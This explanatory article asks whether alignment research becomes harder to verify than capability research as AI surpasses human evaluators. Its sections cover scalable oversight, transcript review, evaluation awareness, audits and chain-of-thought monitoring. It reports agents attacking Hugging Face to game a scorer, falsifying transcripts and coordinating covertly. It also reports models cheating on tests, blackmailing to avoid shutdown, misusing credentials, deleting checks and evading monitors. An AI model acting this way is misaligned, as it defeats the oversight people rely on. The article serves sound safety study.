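# Does alignment research become harder to verify as AI surpasses human evaluators?

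## What does it mean for AI to surpass the people who check AI research?

AI research produces claims about AI systems, and somebody has to decide which are true. Much of this research is capability research, which tries to make systems better at tasks such as writing software or proving theorems. Alignment research tries to make systems do what people want. Jan Leike and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), framed its central problem as how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions". People can still check many claims of both sorts, because they can read and test what the systems produce. But on some tasks, AI systems now do better than the people who would grade them.

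A *capability claim* is a claim that a system or method can do something, or do it better than before. An *alignment claim* is a claim that a system behaves, and will keep behaving, as its developers and users intend. The *evaluator* is whoever decides whether a claim is true, which may be one person, a group, or a team using software tools. The labels "capability" and "alignment" fit claims better than projects, because a single project can support both kinds of claim. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers tends to make it both more obedient and better at completing tasks.

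### A claim of each kind

In late 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave fifteen language models a version of a test that 607 human reviewers took in 2008. For the original test, researchers planted methodological errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomizing patients, in three papers on clinical trials. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the errors, according to GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*.

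"Claude Opus 5.5 can find such errors" is a capability claim. An evaluator can check it against a list of the errors, because somebody planted them. The list is *ground truth*, meaning the correct answer used to score a judgment or a model's output. An evaluator who has the list doesn't need to be as good as Claude at finding errors.

In his essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky works through an example of an alignment claim. Researchers notice that their AI systems sometimes give wrong answers, or write software that falsifies a metric instead of improving what the metric measures. They change the training, find fewer incidents afterwards, and would like to claim that the systems have become less deceptive. Karnofsky points out that the training may have done that, but it may also have made the systems better at deceiving researchers undetected, or better at working out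 when they would get caught, so that they behave honestly only then. The count of incidents would fall in all three cases. The evaluator has no list of the deceptions nobody noticed, so she has to infer how many there were by probing the system in new situations and judging which explanation fits best.

Many claims are less clear-cut than these. Karnofsky grants that testing a system for toxic language is fairly straightforward, and some claims about ability rest only on expert opinion. Whether a claim is about ability or alignment therefore doesn't determine whether it is settled by an outcome or by someone's judgment.

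### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom

*Superhuman* means better than the best available human evaluators at a given task, so the term is of little use unless the task is specified. In 2023 Jan Leike co-led a team at OpenAI that aimed to align systems much smarter than people. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, he said that language models were vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts but significantly worse at arithmetic.

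That comparison has since changed in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The next day, two organisations behind Lean, a programming language that checks proofs step by step, certified the proof, which runs to about 17 million lines. James Maynard, a Fields Medal winner, noted that no human yet fully understands it, as reported in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) expects people to look back on the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest mental endeavour.

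Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, thinks this extends very far into other work. In Business Today's *Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'*, he argues that AI research is less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis was, so models are capable of automating it, and that what still holds them back in other fields is know-how, "plumbing" and experimentation. This argument ranks tasks only by difficulty and ignores how easily the results can be checked. Lean could check Alpöge's proof within a day, but no such program exists for deciding which experiment to run next, so a model that excels at work that is easy to check may be ordinary at work that isn't. Alpöge's account of his own project is consistent with this. He says that he steered the work toward a promising approach and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the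 mathematics. By his account, the model had surpassed him at proof, but the research judgment was still his. This is one person's description of one project, and it leaves open whether Claude could have found the approach without him.

The comparison also depends on the evaluator's tools. No person could digest 17 million lines of code, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, but a person with a proof checker could still learn whether the theorem holds. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that he had worked on extensively with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anyone in the field can read a paper of that length, but there is no equivalent of Lean for checking the physics. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes a mixed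 reception, in which Jonathan Oppenheim pointed to problems that the AI had introduced and Peter Woit called the paper a "publicity stunt".

### Falling behind without being outclassed

AI systems now do a large part of the work inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also reported that, as of August 2026, Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition doesn't require the person to understand what they approve. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks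 at raw code anymore.

They conclude that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything that experts could not understand. If they are right, an evaluator may be unable to check a piece of research even when no superhuman system was involved. She could understand every file but would not have time to read them all.

The problem was originally a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) introduced "scalable oversight" with a fictional robot that cleans offices. The designers would like to train the robot on how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the designers use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may learn to cover it up. The user in this example is competent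 to judge an office and lacks only the time.

Two years later, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, described an evaluator who lacks the ability as well. They sorted tasks by the source of the training signal, the feedback on its performance that a system learns from. A computer can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car drives well. Some tasks, such as designing a transit system or making economic policy, are "beyond human scale", meaning that a single person can neither perform them nor make sense of enough information to judge a system that does. Economic growth over several years might eventually show whether a policy worked, but that is too slow for a system to learn from. Christiano and his coauthors proposed that people break such tasks into smaller ones with AI help. They tried the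 idea on five toy problems with computable answers, using a hand-written algorithm in place of the person, and said plainly that the experiments did not show whether people can break up real tasks this way.

Later writers kept the 2016 term "scalable oversight" but changed its meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites the 2016 paper for the question of how to supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed the evaluator's, although the 2016 example was a busy office worker and a robot. Both problems exist in 2026, and they need different remedies. More time, or output that is quicker to read, would help an evaluator who is only overloaded.

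### Karnofsky's four problems

Karnofsky's essay, written for a broad audience, contains an early and direct comparison of AI safety research with AI capabilities research. He wishes that AI safety research worked like car safety research, where engineers crash test cars, drivers try them on quiet roads, and the results predict fairly well what will happen in traffic. He thinks capabilities research mostly works this way, but he argues that safety research may not, for four reasons.

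The apparently less deceptive system illustrates what he calls the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who looked unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. It is hard to tell whether anything intelligent enough to manage appearances is behaving well or only seems to be.

The King Lear problem is that developers can observe an AI system only while they still have the power to shut it down, just as Lear could observe his daughters only while he still held the throne. Karnofsky compares this with Volkswagen's diesel engines, which switched on their emissions controls during laboratory tests and emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxide on the road. He guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the cheating device operated. Neither method transfers easily to AI, because nobody should give a system a real opportunity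 to disempower humanity to see what it does, and researchers may not understand its inner workings well enough to find a similar mechanism for cheating.

The other two problems concern the gap between the systems researchers can study and the ones they worry about. When Karnofsky was writing, AI systems were too weak to show much deception of their supervisors, so studying them was like studying human medicine in lab mice. Systems far beyond human ability might also reason in ways that no present method anticipates, and Karnofsky compares preparing for them to preparing for first contact with extraterrestrials. He closes with an analogy from Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. The applicants include honest people, flatterers and thieves, all of whom understand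 the interview better than the child does.

### The claim and its rivals

Arguments on this subject tend to run together three statements that can be true or false independently:

1. Today the difference in checkability between capability claims and alignment claims may be small.
2. As models pass their evaluators, both kinds of claim become harder to check.
3. Alignment claims suffer more from this than capability claims do.

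Karnofsky's essay supports the view that alignment research suffers more than capability research. But it conflicts with the view that the difference is small today, since he thought capability research was already easier to test. One of his reasons has since weakened, because researchers no longer have to study misbehaviour in systems too weak to show it. Bodkin and colleagues cite documented cases of models gaming their tests and circumventing system controls, along with evidence of scheming.

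The case for a general decline is that, as Leike observed in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the difficulty of the tasks people can reliably evaluate unaided does not increase as AI improves.

Alignment claims would be harder to verify than claims about ability because ability tends to leave results that an outsider can measure, whereas an alignment claim also covers what a system does unobserved and what it will do later. A more able system may also be better at telling a test from real use. In an example from TIME's profile of Leike, a chief executive asks a future model how to maximise profits and receives a plan too complex for her to evaluate. If she carries it out, the accounts will eventually show whether the model was good at making money, but they might not show whether the plan also served to gain the model power for an agenda of its own.

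There are good reasons to doubt this asymmetry. The volume of unread code and experiments is a problem for capability research as well as alignment research. Many of the most important abilities also lack ground truth. For example, the claim that a model gives better advice on economic policy than the best economists is a capability claim, and by the reasoning of Christiano and colleagues, nobody will be able to score it soon. A system that can feign honesty could presumably feign incompetence too. On this view, capability and alignment claims stay about equally easy to check, and whether a particular claim can be checked depends on whether it has an outcome that anyone can measure.

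Others accept that unaided people will fall behind but expect checking tools to improve as fast as the models. Their best example so far is Lean. Bowman and colleagues also found that people who talked a task over with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either the assistant or the people alone. The test on medical papers supports this view too, since the human reviewers of 2008 caught only 27% of the planted errors and even the weakest of the fifteen models caught more than half. That gap probably overstates the models' advantage. Nobody had told the human reviewers to list every flaw, and many may have stopped at the first one that justified rejecting the paper. The computer scientist Nihar Shah, quoted in GeekWeek, calls the comparison somewhat unfair because a model does not stop looking. The test also worked only because somebody knew where the errors were. Nobody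 has a list of the flaws in a model that comes out of ordinary training, so a tool for checking such a model can't be scored the same way.

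## Which research claims are settled by outcomes, and which by judgment?

Rust's team used *outcome-grounded verification* when they scored models against a list of planted errors. This means checking a claim against a result that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, either in the world or in a formal system such as Lean. Physicists who read Chandrasekaran's preprint on quantum gravity had to decide for themselves whether the reasoning was good, which is *judgment-grounded verification*.

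Most checks combine outcomes and judgment. When a programmer runs code against tests, her opinion doesn't affect whether it passes, but somebody wrote the tests and decided that passing them is a good sign. Other checks treat an expert's opinion as ground truth. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes "sandwiching" evaluations, in which researchers pay someone with more expertise than the people in the experiment to provide better answers. These answers are as good as an outcome only while the expert is right. Leike expects the method to stop working at some point because there will be no better expert to hire.

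### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Leike places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the same distinction. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they do about what a research paper implies.

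A fuzzy task can still have a right answer, but the person grading it may be unable to find it. One of Leike's examples is determining whether an AI agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on the forum LessWrong, gives two reasons why a task may be hard to evaluate: the goal may be unclear, or it may be hard to check whether anyone achieved a clear goal. More careful instructions would help with an unclear goal, but they wouldn't help a grader determine whether the agent harmed anyone.

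People can reliably judge many fuzzy tasks. Almost anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues put writing in this group too, and think models write well partly because people give them reliable feedback on it. They worry about a narrower class, *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Systematic flaws are a problem because hiring more graders and averaging their answers only helps when their mistakes are unrelated. If the graders all make the same mistake, adding more of them makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

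Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led them to abandon it. Expert judgment had failed, but physicists could correct the mistake because they could test their ideas by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues note that such correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify with confidence. They claim that alignment research also contains many tasks that are hard to verify, and they support this mainly with argument and history. They don't measure how often alignment researchers misjudge a result, which would require the ground truth that these tasks lack.

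### Carlsmith's three kinds of research

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts whole areas of research by how people evaluate the work.

Carlsmith uses the term *number-go-up* research for work where the main question is whether a precise metric improved. His standard example is a language model's error in predicting internet text. Capability research has many such metrics, and he has the impression that people sometimes think this makes AI development uniquely easy.

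*Normal science* covers fields like biology and physics. Scientists in these fields ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well conducted or which hypothesis best fits the data. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of answering them, which he credits to experiments that keep testing ideas against new data and to formal methods such as mathematical proof. He thinks fields are weaker where these are missing. For instance, neuroscientists have limited experimental access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments.

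*Conceptual research* can't be tested empirically or checked formally at the time when someone needs to evaluate it. People have to judge it by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer. Philosophy and forecasts of the distant future are typical examples, and disagreement about them is widespread and persistent. The category depends on how people can check the work, not on how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as normal science because physicists could check its mathematics and its predictions.

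By this scheme, much alignment research is normal science. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways, other researchers could repeat the experiment and test rival explanations. Other alignment work is conceptual, such as attempts to define agency or to critique a safety method that nobody can test yet. Some conceptual work has become normal science. Carlsmith notes that early arguments about deceptive AI were largely theoretical, and that researchers became able to test some of them as models improved. He calls his whole picture "highly simplified", and his view of how well each field evaluates its work is an informed impression that he has not backed with measurements.

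### Feedback that is too dangerous to get

Some claims could be settled by a known outcome, but producing that outcome could be disastrous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026), a note for colleagues on the AI Security Institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Griffin compares this to drug testing. Giving a new drug to patients is the most direct way to learn whether it works, but if it fails, the patient is already dead. A petri dish experiment endangers nobody, but a drug that works there may not work in patients.

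Griffin thinks capability researchers can move between these extremes by fairly gradual steps. A developer who wants an economically productive AI could train it to increase the value of a virtual trading account, then of a real one, and finally to raise the valuation of a whole company by any legal means. Each step gives more direct feedback on what the developer wants and carries more financial and legal risk. Griffin thinks an irresponsible company might in practice get some feedback several times even at the last step. He claims only that the developer can find out without much danger whether the AI makes money, and he adds that it could still be misaligned.

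A firm can learn from an AI that loses money because the loss appears in the firm's accounts, and the firm can usually still change the AI and try again. A dangerous system might conceal the harm it does, or do so much harm that nobody can correct it. This is why Leike says he wouldn't want to run an outcome-based evaluation of whether an agent's actions harmed a person. Carlsmith draws the same contrast between mistakes in the two kinds of research. If an AI cheats and ruins a training run, the researchers lose some time and start again, but they may not get a second attempt if it leaves a critical flaw in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe to deploy.

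Karnofsky's King Lear problem makes deployment a poor test of alignment, even for someone willing to take the risk, because a year without incident might only mean that the system had not yet had a good opportunity to misbehave.

Researchers therefore study *alignment proxies*, which they can safely measure in place of alignment itself. Bowkis and colleagues mention honesty tests, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on *model organisms*, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known flaw. Measuring a proxy can give a fairly clear result, but it takes judgment to decide what that result implies about a more capable model in a situation that nobody can safely stage.

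Medicine also relies on proxies and still produces drugs that work, but some patients eventually take the drug, so medical researchers learn which laboratory results to trust. Alignment researchers can check their proxies in a similar way for minor misbehaviour, which appears when people use a model, but not for the disasters that worry them most. Griffin considers it an open question whether any alignment tasks offer feedback that is both fairly safe and fairly direct. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether AI improves in small steps or in jumps. If the steps are small, today's model is a reasonable stand-in for the next one, much as a cautious trial in a few volunteers is for a larger trial.

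### Six claims sorted by what would settle them

Suppose a company has trained a new model, and its researchers make six claims about it.

| Claim | Kind | What would settle it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| It predicts unseen text with lower error than the previous model | Capability | A calculation | Whether lower error makes it more useful |
| It passes more coding tasks | Capability | Running the tests | Whether the tests catch bad code and resemble real work |
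| It earned a profit as a trading agent | Capability | The accounts | Whether it was skilful or lucky |
| It cheats less on a known test | Alignment | A count of the cheating | Whether it also cheats less elsewhere |
| It has no hidden aim | Alignment | No result now available | How much weight each proxy deserves |
| The method that trained it will still work on the next generation | Either | Training the next generation and testing it | Whether today's evidence carries over |

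The claim about profit has an objective outcome, but that outcome may be weak evidence, since one good month could be luck. Carlsmith points out that long-term results like these are scarce and slow to arrive. Until enough of them come in, the company has to judge the agent's strategy on its merits.

The claim about cheating is about alignment, but in some ways it is easier to settle than the one about profit. Developers can give a model coding tasks that nobody can solve honestly, so a model that appears to succeed must have cheated. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 by default tries to cheat on such tasks 45% of the time. If a later model did so 10% of the time, anyone with access to both models and the test could confirm the drop. But the drop would not show that the later model was more honest in general, since it might only be better at recognising impossible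 tasks.

Evidence can refute the claim that a model has no hidden aim, but can't easily confirm it. Investigators would refute it by catching the model pursuing a concealed aim. If a thousand investigations find nothing, the aim may be absent or well hidden. How reassuring those investigations are depends on how likely they were to find such an aim, which researchers also have to estimate.

The last claim could belong to either field. If the method is meant to make models better at coding, researchers can train the next model and run the tests. If it is meant to prevent hidden aims, they also have to establish that the more capable model has none. Carlsmith describes a way to gather evidence beforehand. Researchers who can grade physics problems of difficulty one and two, but not three, can train a model on the easiest problems and test it on the middle ones. Its score on the middle problems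 is an outcome, and it gives them some reason to expect a similar result on the hardest. Carlsmith warns that this inference fails if the model is deliberately misleading the researchers.

### Judgment in capability research, scores in alignment research

A capability researcher can score a finished model much more easily than a plan for the next one. Carlsmith, who is not a capability researcher, believes the field depends on creativity, interpreting data and judging which experiments to run first. Griffin agrees that a research idea is hard to evaluate in isolation, but notes that it eventually either leads to better benchmark results or doesn't. A reader commenting on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* goes further and suggests that capability claims can ultimately be checked against revenue from AI, while alignment claims rest only on fallible human judgment.

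Outcomes may support capability claims less firmly than published scores suggest. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks because tasks that are hard to grade get left out. The bias would be worst for long tasks, since the series holds that long software tasks are more often fuzzy. Its examples of hard-to-grade work include writing a strategy document and doing exploratory research. So if a developer claims that its model can do a month of an engineer's work, the score covers only the gradable part of that month, and somebody has to judge how far the result applies to the rest. Alignment researchers make the same kind of inference when they rely on a proxy.

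Alignment research is more measurable than its reputation suggests. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) lists several areas where researchers now have ways to measure progress. They rate some methods of supervising stronger models by *performance gap recovered*, the share of a strong model's potential that training by a weaker supervisor brings out. They assess models before release by *automated auditing*, in which one AI tries to provoke a model into misbehaving in staged scenarios and another AI grades the model's behavior.

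Researchers calculate the performance gap recovered using tasks with known answers, so in those experiments the score is an outcome. An auditing score instead summarises an AI grader's judgments. Bowkis and colleagues add that automated testing involves many smaller judgments, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what a model did. Leike calls auditing very imperfect, though he considers it the best available measure of alignment. He expects that once researchers can no longer understand what models do on many tasks, work on alignment will feel like improving a score on a test that they can't inspect and don't fully trust.

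Bowkis and colleagues accept that both fields contain fuzzy tasks but think alignment research contains more of them, because capability researchers can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat. Leike's team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 trying to get better results from models on hard fuzzy tasks and, by his account, made little progress. He is still fairly relaxed about research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, because such decisions take up only a small fraction of his team's time. He also suggests that models could make up for weaker taste by trying many experiments, including ones that a person with better taste would skip, and then replicating the interesting findings many times. This would weed out flukes but would not expose a proxy that measures the wrong thing, because every replication would use the same proxy.

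## Why can evidence of alignment be checked today?

Researchers today have a fair chance of noticing when an alignment proxy measures the wrong thing, because they can read what the model did in *transcripts*, which record its instructions, its actions and the results. Many also include the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models "aren't really superhuman yet". People can read and understand what the models produce, and he says Anthropic relies on this when it makes training data, reviews transcripts and evaluates progress.

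Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, had made a similar point two months earlier in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025). He writes that an evaluator who can tell from a transcript whether the model misbehaved has ground truth, so developers can fix the fault and check again. If the model is smarter than she is, its actions may be too complex for her to follow, or its faults too subtle for her to catch. Hubinger thinks this hasn't really happened yet, and that people can still understand current models by directly reviewing what they do.

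Leike and Hubinger disagree about how reassuring this is. Leike has never been more optimistic about alignment, while Hubinger remains very worried. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, agrees with them about the limit. "Once the models are qualitatively very superhuman, lots of stuff starts breaking down," he says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*.

### People reading transcripts

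An evaluator reading the transcript of a model's run has to understand the task well enough to tell misconduct from ordinary work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications too, and turned off security alerts. An evaluator who knows what the alerts are for can see that this was a mistake, but one who doesn't might take it for a routine change of settings.

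Some transcripts are now so long that reviewers benefit from AI help. Hubinger attributes this to how much the models do, and doesn't think they are doing anything that people fundamentally can't oversee. So people at Anthropic could check any given transcript, though Leike reports that Claude does most of his team's transcript reading.

An investigation in the summer of 2026 tested how well this division of labour works. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given them tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit a specified software flaw, and had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation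 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, all with the chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a message board they had set up without permission.

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks. They discussed this openly in their reasoning, where they also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. To test how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the agents in their dataset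 accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process), so nobody could read them all. The investigators gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time. The agents, for example, left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and invented differences between two datasets.

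Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an attacking agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's write-up didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another Sol agent to review the case, it replied that the first write-up may have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the submission.

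There were reasons to distrust both the records and the analysis. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it lied to them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but they may have missed more skillful ones. Estimates of how many agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts also depended on the criteria. A narrow reading gave at least 20%, while earlier estimates with looser criteria, which included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer, gave around 50%.

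METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors, but that nobody could have done the work in six days without AI. Spot checks were hard because the messages made little sense without a lot of context, but when the investigators had that context, they could tell that Sol was wrong. They were mainly short of time, and investigators in that position can still choose which passages to read closely.

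### Fixed behavioural tests

In a fixed test, a developer writes scenarios and a scoring rule, then measures how often the model does something, such as ignoring a warning. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) classes these tests as a way to measure known risks. They are useful for comparing models and for noticing when a new one is worse than earlier ones. But the designer has to know what good behaviour would look like in each scenario and correctly predict how the model will understand the scenario.

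In September 2026, internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, didn't identify the evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. OpenAI had faced a trade-off between making the model persist with difficult tasks and keeping it from taking unauthorised actions, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

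People can still recognise these faults by comparing what a model did with what the user allowed and with the model's own account. The public evidence for the decision is thin, mostly Jain's description, but a company has little reason to invent a failure that prevents it from launching a product. A pass would have been harder to interpret, since a model may behave well only because it has recognised that it is being tested.

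### When a model recognises the test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to consult written principles against covert action before acting. After the training, the share of tests in which the models took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers cautioned that the models' growing evaluation awareness could have confounded the results, according to BrainAI Pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025).

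In a study that OpenAI cites and Infobae summarises, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the usual fear, that a model which recognises a test will look safer than it is. Depending on the model, the models mentioned an evaluation in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

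According to Hsu and Arnesen, the models' scores depended partly on whether they correctly guessed the test's purpose. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they guessed that it was about respecting warnings, which was correct, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their input, presumably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions.

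The evidence for this explanation isn't conclusive. The guesses weren't randomly assigned, so some scenarios may have been confusing in ways that caused both a wrong guess and a failure. The tests also matched the real cases only approximately. But Hsu and Arnesen could investigate the question only because the models wrote down their guesses in readable language. Without that text, they would have seen a gap between the test and real use but had much less evidence to explain it.

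Leike has evidence that models' awareness of being tested had little effect on Anthropic's results in 2025. While developing Claude Opus 4.5, the company found and removed training data that caused much of the model's evaluation awareness. If the model had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, it should then have behaved worse. In the end it was both less aware and less misaligned. Leike's best guess is that evaluation awareness has some effect, but a minor one compared with Anthropic's progress. He doesn't extend this to other companies' models.

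Models have become better at spotting tests since then. OpenAI reports that each generation notices more of the clues, such as inconsistent responses from simulated tools or obstacles that look staged. A scenario that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, announced in September 2026, also shows much higher evaluation awareness than before. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz finds mixed evidence on how much this awareness affected the results.

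One way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to build them from real work. OpenAI does this with anonymised conversations, but has found that a model can still detect inconsistencies in the simulated tool responses. Hubinger recommends testing models on real internal usage, though he expects them to recognise even those tests eventually, because the data will always come from the past and differ systematically from later usage.

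### Automated auditing

A fixed test covers only the scenarios its designers wrote in advance. In an automated audit, a person supplies a starting point and lets an AI explore from there. Leike's examples of starting points include a shopping assistant for the dark web and a model that faces imminent shutdown unless it harms people. Someone still has to check that the AI judge's grades match a careful reader's conclusions. A judge that reads as charitably as Sol did in METR's investigation would give a misaligned model a good score.

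Leike bases much of his optimism on these audits. In early 2025 he was nervous enough to write an internal memo about the direction of the field. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on coding tests, OpenAI's o3 "lies a lot", and early versions of Claude Opus 4 set records for deception, though Anthropic reduced most of it before release. In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September, scored as much more aligned than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5, released in November, scored better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

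Anthropic used fairly simple interventions to stop models from taking harmful actions on their own initiative, such as blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. It added some example data and training prompts, along with synthetic data for the system that scores answers during training. The measured rate of such behaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there. Anthropic audited its own models, but Leike says fixed tests and users' impressions are consistent with its results.

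Hubinger accepts that current models are mostly well aligned, but he thinks developers have so far faced only the easy version of the problem. The misaligned models they have found by accident wrote their intentions in their reasoning, misbehaved openly, and showed their misalignment in fake scenarios. Developers could therefore see whether a fix had worked.

Hubinger expects this to change, partly because models are getting better at hiding things and partly because of how training selects among the characters a model can play. A weak model imitates a superintelligent AI badly, so training that rewards success favours less ambitious characters, such as robots from fiction. He attributes melodramatic behaviour like blackmail to these characters. A stronger model might do better by acting as it thinks a real superintelligence would. If it imagined a misaligned superintelligence, it could hide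 its own misalignment much more skilfully. This is a prediction, and Hubinger says most of the misalignment seen so far still looks like the cruder kind.

Leike's warning about improving a score on a test that nobody can inspect also applies to audits. At present, when a score rises, a researcher can read the transcripts to see whether the model behaved better or only found a way to get higher marks from the judge.

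OpenAI's audits have produced findings that people can confirm. The company gives auditing agents a lot of computing power to search for failures. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish tasks, deleting checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. An engineer can verify these failures by identifying the owner of the credentials, locating the deleted check, or finding that the original record is missing. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説* notes that an audit can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use, because the auditor is deliberately trying to provoke them.

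### Monitoring the chain of thought

Developers also use monitors, usually other AI models, to read a model's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. The reasoning can reveal intentions that are unclear from the model's actions, and METR's investigators relied on it to work out what the attacking agents were trying to do. This works only if people or their monitors can understand the reasoning, and if it reflects what actually drives the model's behaviour.

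OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of the shelved model, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can do under instruction but shows little about what it tends to do. Astra did better than Sol on tests of alignment itself. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

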